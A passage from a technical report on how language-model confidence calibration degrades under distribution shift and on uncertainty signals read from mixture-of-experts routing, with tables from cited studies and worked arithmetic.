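| Laplace-LoRA | 1, plus the curvature estimate | 1 forward pass, plus gradients for the answer logits |

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the correctness-only model wrote 92 tokens per HotpotQA answer and the RLCR model wrote 113 without its analysis, so most of the RLCR model's extra length is the analysis. For Laplace-LoRA, Yang and colleagues measured 1 to 5% more memory during fine-tuning and about 10% more time. They computed the curvature ten times during fine-tuning, and estimate that computing it once would add about 1%. The random draws in the last step add almost no computation because they involve only a few logits. Dropout and ensembles repeat the full forward pass for each sample or ensemble member, so with ten dropout samples,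 a 100-token answer would take 1,000 forward passes instead of 100 (own arithmetic).

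## What distribution shift does to calibration

Temperature scaling, calibration rewards and Bayesian averaging all depend on the data used to fit them. At best, they make a model's confidence match its accuracy on average over questions like the ones in that data. When the questions change, confidence can stop matching accuracy even though the model is the same.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.75 and a mean confidence of 0.80 on familiar questions. On a new set, its confidence stays at 0.80 but its accuracy falls to 0.36. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so its lower limit rises from 0.05 to 0.44. To stay calibrated, the model would have to lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell, and that amount can't be determined from the familiar questions.

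### A change in the mix of questions

The same drop can occur even if the model does as well as before on every kind of question. Suppose it gets 88% of easy questions and 23% of hard ones right. Its accuracy is 0.75 on a test where 80% of the questions are easy and 0.36 on a test where 20% are. The table compares three models that give identical answers but differ in confidence. Its numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is my own.

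| Model | Confidence, easy / hard | ECE, 80% easy | ECE, 20% easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Partly separated | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated on each kind | 0.88 / 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

On the mostly easy test, the flat model has a lower ECE than the partly separated one because its calibration errors on easy and hard questions cancel. On the mostly hard test, the flat model has the higher ECE. Someone who chose between these two models by their ECE on the original data would therefore pick the one that does worse after the shift.

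The third model is safe for a simple reason. Let g stand for the kind of question. The accuracy at confidence q is

P(right | c = q) = Σ_g P(g | c = q) · P(right | c = q, g).

If answers given with confidence q are correct a fraction q of the time for every kind of question, changing only the mix of questions leaves the model calibrated at q. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala et al., 2025) proposes corrections that aim for this stronger form of calibration, within each group of questions and answers. It protects only against changes in the mix of the chosen groups, so a new subject or a drop in accuracy within a group can still ruin calibration. In a mixture-of-experts model, new inputs can also change how often the router uses each expert.

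Distribution shift can also lower ECE by accident. A model with a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.75 is underconfident by 0.15. If harder questions lower its accuracy to 0.60 while its confidence stays the same, the gap closes, although the model is no better at predicting its own errors.

### Corrupted images and scrambled advertising data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. The researchers trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also trained a model to predict ad clicks, then replaced a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over all the shifted versions of each dataset.

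| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Test-time dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of 10 models | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped on distorted images, but its advantage shrank as the distortion grew. It was worse than no correction on the advertising data. Ensembles did best on images, and five models gave most of the benefit. Their ECE on the advertising data was no better than a single model's, although their Brier score was better at most levels of shift.

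Ovadia and colleagues also found that better calibration on ordinary test data usually did not lead to better calibration after a shift. Their advice to use ensembles may not apply to fine-tuned language models, because they trained every ensemble member from scratch, whereas LoRA adapters share a frozen model. In the Laplace-LoRA experiments, ensembling three separately trained adapters reduced ECE only a little.

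### The same questions in other languages

Translating a question changes the input but not the subject or the correct answer. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU in English and in human translations into 14 other languages. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer letter, and each prompt included eight solved examples in the language of the question.

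| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
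| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, was almost as well calibrated in other languages as in English. Calibration worsened more for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29 languages, and most for LLaMA3, which was trained mostly on English. Olmo3 was slightly better calibrated outside English, but it was poorly calibrated everywhere. AUROC fell for all eight models, so even Qwen3's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

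The models also erred in different directions. Aya was overconfident in every language, while Zhou and colleagues describe LLaMA3 as underconfident outside English. Chinese must be an exception, because LLaMA3's ECE there was 0.419 and its accuracy was 23%, and a model that is only ever underconfident can't have an ECE above its accuracy (own arithmetic). In Yoruba, LLaMA3's ECE was just 0.082 because its low confidence happened to be close to its accuracy of 27%, which was near the 25% expected from guessing.

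Part of LLaMA3's underconfidence may come from the answer format. In German, its accuracy was 0.444 and its ECE was 0.258. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was 0.444 − 0.258 = 0.186. The largest of four letter probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.25, so the model must then have given some probability to tokens other than the letters (own arithmetic). However, Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between languages persisted with other scoring methods and in free-text answers.

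They also measured calibration at earlier layers by applying the final output map to each layer and reading off the probability of the model's eventual answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then got worse. They suggest that English-centred training reshapes the last layers at the expense of other languages. Averaging the better-calibrated layers reduced ECE, but choosing those layers requires questions with graded answers.

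### New subjects, formats and dates

Calibration also varies between subjects within a single test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that nearly all of the 15 models it covers were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, but it also reports severe overconfidence on spatial and word-lookup questions. When a question allowed only a guess, models tended to state 25% even if they were right much more often. Five of the 15 scored worse than the Brier score of 0.1875 that a model gets by stating 25% on guesses that are right a quarter of the time.

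When a model is trained to state its confidence accurately, the improvement partly carries over to other kinds of questions, as it did with RLCR. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics, and their calibration also improved on graduate-level science and trivia. It treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, separately as a more extreme shift.

A correction can also worsen calibration when applied to new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted corrections on mathematics problems in some languages and tested them in others. Its main method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that relies on token probabilities worked well on the data it was fitted to, but was worse than no correction when fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied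 to another.

Changing the format of a question can be enough to spoil calibration, as it did when GPT-3.5 gave its confidence in a separate message. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) instead gave frontier models evidence that was either clean or buried. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. This gap was stable, so the buried evidence can't explain its overconfidence.

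Published tests of calibration by date are hard to find, but the mechanism is clear. Suppose a model answers 90% of factual questions correctly, with 0.90 confidence, and events after its training change the answers to 10% of them. If the changes are unrelated to its earlier errors and it keeps giving its old answers, its accuracy falls to 0.81 (own arithmetic). The questions read the same as before, so they give no sign that the model should lower its confidence. A search tool could supply the new answers, but it would also change the model's input.

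### Humanity's Last Exam

Difficult questions have produced some of the largest calibration errors. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert questions in over a hundred subjects and asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They measured calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which is at least as large as ECE. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard uses the same measure.

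A model's mean confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most the calibration error, so accuracy plus calibration error is an upper limit on mean confidence. The last column shows this limit, calculated for this report.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *At launch, January 2025* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.041 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
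| o1 | 0.080 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 0.085 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| *Leaderboard, 2026* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.362 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.443 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.464 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Second place, late November | 0.465 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| First place, late November | 0.548 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

Calibration errors have roughly halved since the launch, but much of the improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that always stated 94% confidence would have the same calibration error as the first-place model. The second-place model is different because its mean confidence is at most 67%. Accuracy doesn't determine calibration, though, since two other models on the leaderboard have similar accuracies, 0.216 and 0.203, but calibration errors of 0.72 and 0.34.

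The way Phan and colleagues selected questions also raises the calibration error. They accepted a question only if several leading models failed on it. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.90 and gets 900 right. On a test made up of the 100 it got wrong, its accuracy would be zero and its ECE would be 0.90 (own arithmetic). The effect is strongest for the models used in the filtering, but it also applies to later models that make the same mistakes. The launch figures therefore don't show how overconfident these models are on hard questions in general. Errors in the answer key add to the apparent overconfidence, and the Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version of the test.

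Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer and have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have the largest possible calibration error.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) avoids filtering by past failures of this kind. It asked one frontier model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then had the model attempt them.

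| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model solved nine problems. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, and its ECE was 0.513. Its AUROC was 0.714, so its probabilities could still help in choosing which problems to try first, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. Temperature scaling cannot bring a yes/no probability below 0.5, so it would leave the model overconfident by at least 0.40 (own arithmetic).

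### Training on OpenBookQA and testing on ARC and MMLU

Several papers on mixture-of-experts methods share one test of distribution shift. It has three steps.

1. Fine-tune the model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options, and measure accuracy and ECE on its test questions.
2. Without further training, measure both on ARC, a set of school science questions. This is the *near shift*.
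3. Measure both on professional subjects from MMLU, such as law and medicine. This is the *far shift*.

The question format stays almost the same throughout, so the test does not measure how well a method copes with new formats. Subject and difficulty change together. For a model fine-tuned on elementary science, a law question is both unfamiliar and harder. If ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the cause could be the new subject, the lower accuracy or both. A method that lowers confidence everywhere would also look good on the far shift, because lowering confidence helps wherever accuracy drops.

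ARC's Easy and Challenge versions differ in difficulty but cover roughly the same subject, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of difficulty. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) uses a related design, fine-tuning Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and testing it on ARC-Challenge, other science questions and common-sense questions. Isolating the effect of subject would require law questions that are as easy for the model as elementary science questions.

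"Far" also means far only from the fine-tuning data. The underlying model's pre-training data included plenty of legal and medical text, and may have covered medicine more thoroughly than some topics in school science. The test therefore measures how well calibration holds up on data unlike the fine-tuning data, not how a model behaves on material entirely new to it.

Small test sets also inflate ECE. A calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 on OpenBookQA's 500 test questions. With ten equally filled bins and 50% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.03 on MMLU's professional law test, which has about 1,500 questions, and 0.08 on the professional medicine test, which has about 270 (own arithmetic). Differences of a few hundredths between methods or subjects may therefore mean little.

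### Refitting the temperature on new questions

The most direct fix is to grade some answers to the new questions and refit the temperature. In the opening example, suppose every question has four options, and the model gives its top answer 0.80 and divides the rest equally. A temperature of about 1.1 lowers confidence to the original accuracy of 0.75, but the new questions need about 4.8. That higher temperature would leave the model underconfident by 0.39 on the original questions (own arithmetic). *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that overconfidence was Mistral-7B's main error on shifted data, and that the paper's own training method corrected it more robustly than temperature scaling.

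Refitting assumes that the graded questions are typical of the new ones and that a single number can describe the error. It also needs enough graded questions. At an accuracy of 0.36, the estimated accuracy would typically be off by about 0.05 with 50 graded answers and about 0.03 with 200 (own arithmetic).

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how badly an old correction can fit new data. Its probe was trained to judge whether a video model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.104 and 0.144 on familiar data and 0.808 on an outside test. Its accuracy on that test was 0.138 with the old decision threshold and 0.868 with one chosen on the new data. This improvement does not establish that the probe's scores were informative. If the old threshold gave every case the less common label, giving every case the other label would score 0.862 (own arithmetic).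 Graded examples from the new data helped only when the share of positive cases had changed, and otherwise made accuracy slightly worse.

Several methods try to do without graded answers:

- *Thermometer* (2024) trains a separate model to predict a suitable temperature from a new task's questions. This assumes that the link between questions and miscalibration in earlier tasks also holds in the new one.
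- *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a chat model's confidence towards that of its base model on ungraded questions. It depends on the base model being calibrated on those questions.
- Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, train a model during use to match its own P(True), the probability it gives to its answer being true. Training starts only when the inputs shift, and used 6 to 26% of the questions.

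Hedna and colleagues report that ECE fell by 56 to 78% across four small models and four subjects. The method assumes that P(True) is better calibrated than stated confidence on the new questions. This was true in their tests, but Kadavath and colleagues had found P(True) poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no graded examples, so whether the assumption holds may depend on the model.

### Weighting old examples by their likeness to new ones

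*Importance weighting* reuses old graded answers but gives more weight to those that resemble the new questions. The weight of a question x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of how common such a question is in the new data to how common it is in the old. Averages over the old data with these weights equal ordinary averages over the new data, so a temperature fitted to the weighted log loss suits the new questions.

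In the example with easy and hard questions, the share of easy ones falls from 80% to 20%. Easy questions get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and hard ones 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted accuracy on the old data is

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.23 = 0.36,

which is the accuracy on the new data (own arithmetic).

Real questions don't come with such labels, so one usually trains a classifier, or *discriminator*, to tell old questions from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of each, a question that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This step requires new questions but not their answers.

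*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of transferring corrections for language-model judges between domains, gives two conditions for importance weighting. The right answer to a given input must stay the same, which rules out facts that have changed since the old data was collected. The old data must also contain every kind of input found in the new data. Elementary science questions can't be reweighted to represent law questions, so the method helps little with a shift as large as the one from OpenBookQA to MMLU. When weighting fails, it is hard to tell from the failure alone which condition was violated, or whether the weights were just poorly estimated.

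Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data, because a few data points get most of the weight. In the example, 1,000 old answers count as about 308 equally weighted ones (own arithmetic).

### BUDDY

*BUDDY* combines old and new data in three steps. It is meant for cases such as healthcare, where a developer has a large graded dataset and a small one from the place of use.

1. Fit an ensemble of calibrators, which correct the language model's confidence, on the large dataset.
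2. Fit a separate temperature for each group of questions, so that overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.
3. Adapt the result to the new data by minimising a *tilted* average of the losses, with a discriminator giving more weight to examples that resemble the new ones.

A tilted average of losses L_i with tilt t is (1/t) · ln(mean of exp(t · L_i)). A positive tilt gives large losses more weight. For losses of 0.2 and 1.8, the ordinary average is 1.0 and the tilted average with t = 1 is 1.29 (own arithmetic). The "experts" in *BUDDY*'s full title are members of the calibrating ensemble, not the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts language model.

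*BUDDY* assumes that the two datasets involve the same task and partly overlap. Like importance weighting, it has difficulty with entirely new subjects, although the small new dataset provides some direct evidence about them. It gives guarantees for the estimated group temperatures and the resulting calibration error within groups, and reports consistent improvements on multiple-choice and free-text questions with few new examples.

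### Detecting unfamiliar input

*Out-of-distribution detection* means identifying inputs that differ from the training data. Researchers usually score it by AUROC, here the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and doing well at either one doesn't imply doing well at the other.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 on every familiar question and 0.90 on every unfamiliar one. Its confidence separates the two sets perfectly, giving a detection AUROC of 1, but if its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions is 0.36, its ECE there is 0.54. Another model might have a confidence of 0.70 on every question and an accuracy of 0.70 on both sets. It is calibrated on each set, but its detection AUROC is 0.50 (own arithmetic). This low AUROC is not a flaw if the unfamiliar questions are no harder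 for the model.

Li tests how well the model is calibrated on familiar data and, in separate experiments, how well it detects unfamiliar data. Good results on both do not show whether the model is calibrated on unfamiliar data.

Ovadia and colleagues test distorted inputs separately from inputs that belong to none of the training classes. ECE can be measured on blurred photographs of dogs because they still have a correct label. When a classifier trained on digits is given a letter, none of its possible answers is correct, so any confidence is misplaced. Most of the methods they tested were highly confident on such letters. On images from an unrelated dataset, temperature scaling gave the most spread-out probabilities of any method, even though ensembles and dropout were generally better calibrated on distorted images.

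Detecting unfamiliar questions is useful when a system can decline to answer them or pass them to a person. To convert an unfamiliarity score into a calibrated confidence, a system also needs graded answers to questions with both low and high scores. If accuracy is 0.75 on the low-scoring questions and 0.36 on the high-scoring ones, a correction can assign different confidences to the two groups. The 0.36 applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar question in the graded set, so a correction built on law questions could be wrong for medical questions with the same score.

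## Reading uncertainty from experts and routing in an existing model

Anyone who can run an ordinary mixture-of-experts model's code can record its router weights and expert outputs without retraining it. If the experts disagree more or the router spreads its weights more widely on unfamiliar inputs, these values could indicate when to trust the model less. How well this works depends largely on whether the experts produce predictions or hidden vectors.

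### Splitting the mixture's entropy

Suppose each expert k gives a probability distribution p_k over the possible answers, and the mixture averages them with router weights w_k into p̄ = Σ_k w_k p_k. The mixture's entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = Σ_k w_k H(p_k) + Σ_k w_k KL(p_k ‖ p̄).

The sum of w_k H(p_k) is the experts' average entropy, which is high when the experts are individually unsure. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an expert's distribution is from the mixture's, so the other sum measures the experts' disagreement. The table shows three yes/no cases with two experts, calculated in nats for this report.

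| Experts' probability of yes | Router weights | Mixture | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.405 | 0.325 | 0.080 |

The top two mixtures both report 0.50, but the experts' predictions conflict in only one of them. Researchers often treat this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, because more data could settle which expert is right. The measure misses uncertainty that the experts share, since two experts that both lack relevant training data may each output 0.5. It also depends on the router's weights. In the last row the predictions conflict as much as before, but the disagreement falls from 0.368 to 0.080 because the router gives one expert little weight. The lower value is reasonable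 if that expert specialises in other inputs, but misleading if the router weighted the experts badly.

### A test on driving scenes

In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) tested such measures on the task of assigning a class, such as road or tree, to every pixel of an image. They trained one network on urban scenes and another on highways, froze both, and trained a small router to weight their predictions. For comparison, they averaged the two networks' predictions equally, and ran a single network, trained on all the scenes, with dropout at test time.

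They extracted three measures from the mixture: its total entropy, the experts' disagreement, and the *expert variance*, which is the average squared distance between each expert's probability and the mixture's. To test the measures under distribution shift, they corrupted the test images in 19 ways. For each measure, the table shows how often a patch of the image was either certain and predicted correctly or uncertain and predicted wrongly, summarised over all thresholds for "certain". Higher values are better.

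| Measure | Dropout | Equal-weight average | Mixture of experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total entropy | 0.876 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Disagreement | 0.848 | 0.780 | 0.932 |
| Expert variance | not tested | not tested | 0.719 |

Disagreement in the mixture had the highest score, but the mixture's other two measures did worse than dropout, so the advantage is specific to that combination of model and measure.

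The methods ranked differently on calibration. On the corrupted images, the equal-weight average often had a lower ECE and Brier score than the mixture. On 1,421 uncorrupted images of scene types missing from the training data, the mixture was better calibrated on every measure except maximum calibration error. The entropy of the router's weights barely differed between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so it would not have detected the shift.

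### Mixtures compared with ensembles

The equal-weight average in that experiment is a weak substitute for an ordinary ensemble, whose members all learn from the same data. It gives a network trained only on city streets half the weight on motorway images. In another experiment, on the Cityscapes street images, Pavlitska and colleagues trained every network on the same images from different starting weights. Ensembles of 2, 5 and 10 networks had an ECE of 0.017, 0.017 and 0.018. Mixtures of the same sizes had 0.019, 0.020 and 0.019, and one network with dropout had 0.018. When the experts did not specialise, the router improved neither calibration nor segmentation accuracy.

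The Cityscapes results also show why disagreement needs correction before it can serve as a confidence score. When Pavlitska and colleagues computed calibration from disagreement, the two-network ensemble had an ECE, a maximum calibration error and a Brier score of 0.071 each. All three metrics equal the error rate when a model gives every pixel a confidence of 1, so the confidences derived from disagreement were probably close to 1 almost everywhere (own inference). Such a score may still rank pixels well.

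Sparse experts in a language model resemble an ensemble even less. They share attention layers, each learns only from the tokens the router sends it, and none is trained to make a prediction on its own. Ensemble members disagree where their shared training data doesn't determine the answer, whereas sparse experts may differ because they do different jobs.

### Re-weighting experts against shortcuts

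When each expert outputs a complete prediction, one can also replace the router's weights after training. Honda, Oka and colleagues did this in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024) to counter *shortcuts*, simple patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another may learn to predict "yes" whenever the two share many words.

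They gave BERT, an older language model used here as a classifier, 10 or 15 expert output heads and a router. A penalty during training encouraged the router to send different inputs to different experts, in the hope that the experts would rely on different patterns. At test time, they ignored the router and used one of two rules:

- *Uniform weighting* averages all the experts equally.
- *Argmin weighting* finds the lowest probability that any expert gives to each answer, then picks the answer for which this minimum is highest.

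Suppose three experts give "yes" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, with router weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The router's mixture gives "yes" a probability of 0.73, and uniform weighting gives it 0.57. Argmin weighting compares each answer's lowest probability across the experts, which is 0.1 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so it picks "no" (own arithmetic). This protects against the worst case, in which the dissenting expert should be trusted.

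The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data and on data built to defeat the shortcut, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Data | Plain BERT | Router's weights | Uniform | Argmin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | Ordinary (MNLI) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.830 | 0.810 |
| | Shifted (HANS) | 0.552 | 0.594 | 0.636 | 0.672 |
| Paraphrase | Ordinary (QQP) | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.891 | 0.838 |
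| | Shifted (PAWS) | 0.367 | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.557 |
| Fact checking | Ordinary (FEVER) | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.853 |
| | Shifted (Symmetric v1) | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.622 | 0.618 |

Both rules improved accuracy on all the shifted sets but mostly reduced accuracy on ordinary data. The gain on PAWS is less impressive than it looks, since random guessing would score 0.50 on a yes/no task. Honda and colleagues evaluated accuracy, so the results don't establish that calibration improved. Argmin weighting doesn't produce a usable confidence, because its minimum probabilities need not sum to one.

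To decide when to override the router, they suggest monitoring how similarly it routes the inputs in a batch, which doesn't require labeled data. On a scale from 0 to 1, this similarity rose from 0.017 on ordinary inference data to 0.633 on HANS, and from 0.003 to 0.329 on PAWS, but it fell from 0.136 to 0.082 in fact checking. A change in routing can reveal a shift, but the direction of the change varies by task.

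### Hidden vectors in place of predictions

The entropy split can't be applied directly to a language model whose experts output vectors instead of probabilities. One could force the model to use a single expert per layer to see what each expert would answer alone. But OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 layers and runs 8 experts in each, so there are 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, ways to pick one of the running experts in every layer for a single token (own arithmetic). The later layers also weren't trained on the vectors this would produce.

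The Bayesian version of the split measures disagreement among plausible settings of a model's weights, so it needs a probability distribution over those settings. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) points out that no such distribution is available for a large language model. It treats routing signals as empirical substitutes and cites the driving-scene study as support, although the experts in that study made complete predictions.

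Their substitute for disagreement is the cosine similarity of the expert outputs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the worked example of an MoE layer, the two active experts produced (4, 0) and (0, 2), which are perpendicular, but the experts might be adding different information that leads to the same answer. The measure also partly reflects how concentrated the routing is, because it compares each expert with itself. Two perpendicular outputs score 0.50 with equal router weights and 0.82 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 (own arithmetic).

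### Routing signals and hallucination

The simplest routing signal is *router entropy*, the entropy of the softmax over all the experts. In the four-expert example it is about 1.0 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39 (own arithmetic). Fonseca and colleagues tested it and several other signals on OLMoE and on Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model with 128 routed experts in each layer. The models answered questions from five sets, one of them about news, and another language model, GLM-5.1, marked the false passages using reference evidence where available.

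They also trained a small classifier, InnerExpert, on all the signals combined. It estimates the probability that each token is hallucinated, and an answer's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The host model needs no retraining, but training the classifier requires labeled answers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinated answers, averaged over the five question sets.

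| Method | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Similarity of expert outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Effective number of experts used so far | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Hidden-state score, available in any transformer | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| Semantic uncertainty, 5 sampled answers | 0.770 | 0.584 |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without routing signals | 0.851 | 0.901 |
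| InnerExpert, all signals | 0.882 | 0.912 |

Router entropy was only slightly better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers on OLMoE. On Gemma 4, it tended to be higher for correct answers, the opposite of what an uncertainty score should show. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.673 on Gemma 4, but finding out that it needs reversing requires labeled answers, so router entropy can't be used on a new model without them.

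The combined classifier did much better, but it beat HaluNet, which uses no routing signals, by only 0.031 and 0.011. The two methods also use different classifiers, so even this small gap may not come from routing. InnerExpert works in a single pass, but extracting and scoring the signals makes generation take about three times as long.

Some of the signals accumulate over an answer and may partly measure its length, since a longer answer uses more experts and has more chances to contain an error. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.172 on OLMoE, which also suggests that something other than confidence separates correct from false answers in this data.

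On news questions from January to June 2026, which are later than the classifier's training data, InnerExpert reached 0.928 on OLMoE and 0.938 on Gemma 4. This is an encouraging sign that the ranking holds under a shift in dates. However, each model answered every question twice, once with the evidence in its prompt and once without. A classifier could score well by recognising which answers came from prompts with evidence, because those answers are less likely to be false.

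### Finding weak steps in a chain of reasoning

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses routing to find weak steps in a model's reasoning. The method measures the total softmax share of the chosen experts, which is 0.83 in the four-expert example with two active. It scores each step by combining three statistics: the share's average over the whole step, its average over the first three tokens, and its variation within the step, which lowers the score.

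Deng and colleagues rescale all three statistics within each answer. They note that the resulting score can't be read as a probability or used to compare different answers, because it can be negative and only compares steps within the same answer.

In tests on three MoE models, a simple classifier using the three routing statistics identified bad steps with an AUROC between 0.496 and 0.644. The same kind of classifier using output probabilities had an AUROC between 0.391 and 0.622. Routing did better in 13 of 18 comparisons, but the average AUROC was only 0.574 for routing and 0.541 for output probabilities (own calculation). A step was labeled bad if another model's score put it in the lowest fifth of the steps in its answer, so even a flawless solution has steps labeled bad.

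A weak signal can still be useful for choosing which step to retry. Deng and colleagues had each model rewrite its answer from the lowest-scoring step onwards, up to three times. OLMoE's average accuracy over six tests rose from 0.344 to 0.389. It reached 0.377 when they chose the step by output probabilities and about 0.349 when they chose it at random (I calculated the last average). The gains were similar for the other two models.

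### Why router confidence is loosely tied to correctness

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's choices with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. The study kept four MoE models frozen and measured how much probability each choice of experts gave to the next token of a solution known to be correct. The router chose well on tokens the model was confident about. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, better choices existed, but the router's preferences did not indicate which experts would do better.

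They trace this to training. The language-modelling loss evaluates only the experts that ran, and the term usually added to spread work among experts depends only on their overall usage. Neither gives the router information about how the rejected experts would have done on a particular token, so its weights are least informative where an uncertainty signal would be most valuable.

Router entropy also reflects how many suitable experts a model has. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that this entropy falls from layer to layer in every language, but much faster in languages other than English. According to the paper, this is probably because few experts in the final layers specialise in other languages, while the router has a larger pool to choose from for English. Reading high entropy as uncertainty would therefore make these models appear less certain in English, which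 is usually their strongest language. Li and Wicker instead learn a variance for the router's choices.

### Mixtral against dense models

The MoE design itself may also reduce uncertainty, even when no one reads its internal signals. The 2024 benchmark by Ye and colleagues provides a rough test of this on older models. Each question has six options, and the benchmark measures how many of them a model needs to include to cover the right answer 90% of the time.

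| Model | Design | Accuracy | Average number of options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | 0.641 | 2.43 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | MoE | 0.737 | 2.03 |
| Qwen-14B | Dense | 0.740 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | Dense | 0.465 | 3.09 |
| InternLM-7B | Dense | 0.493 | 3.41 |

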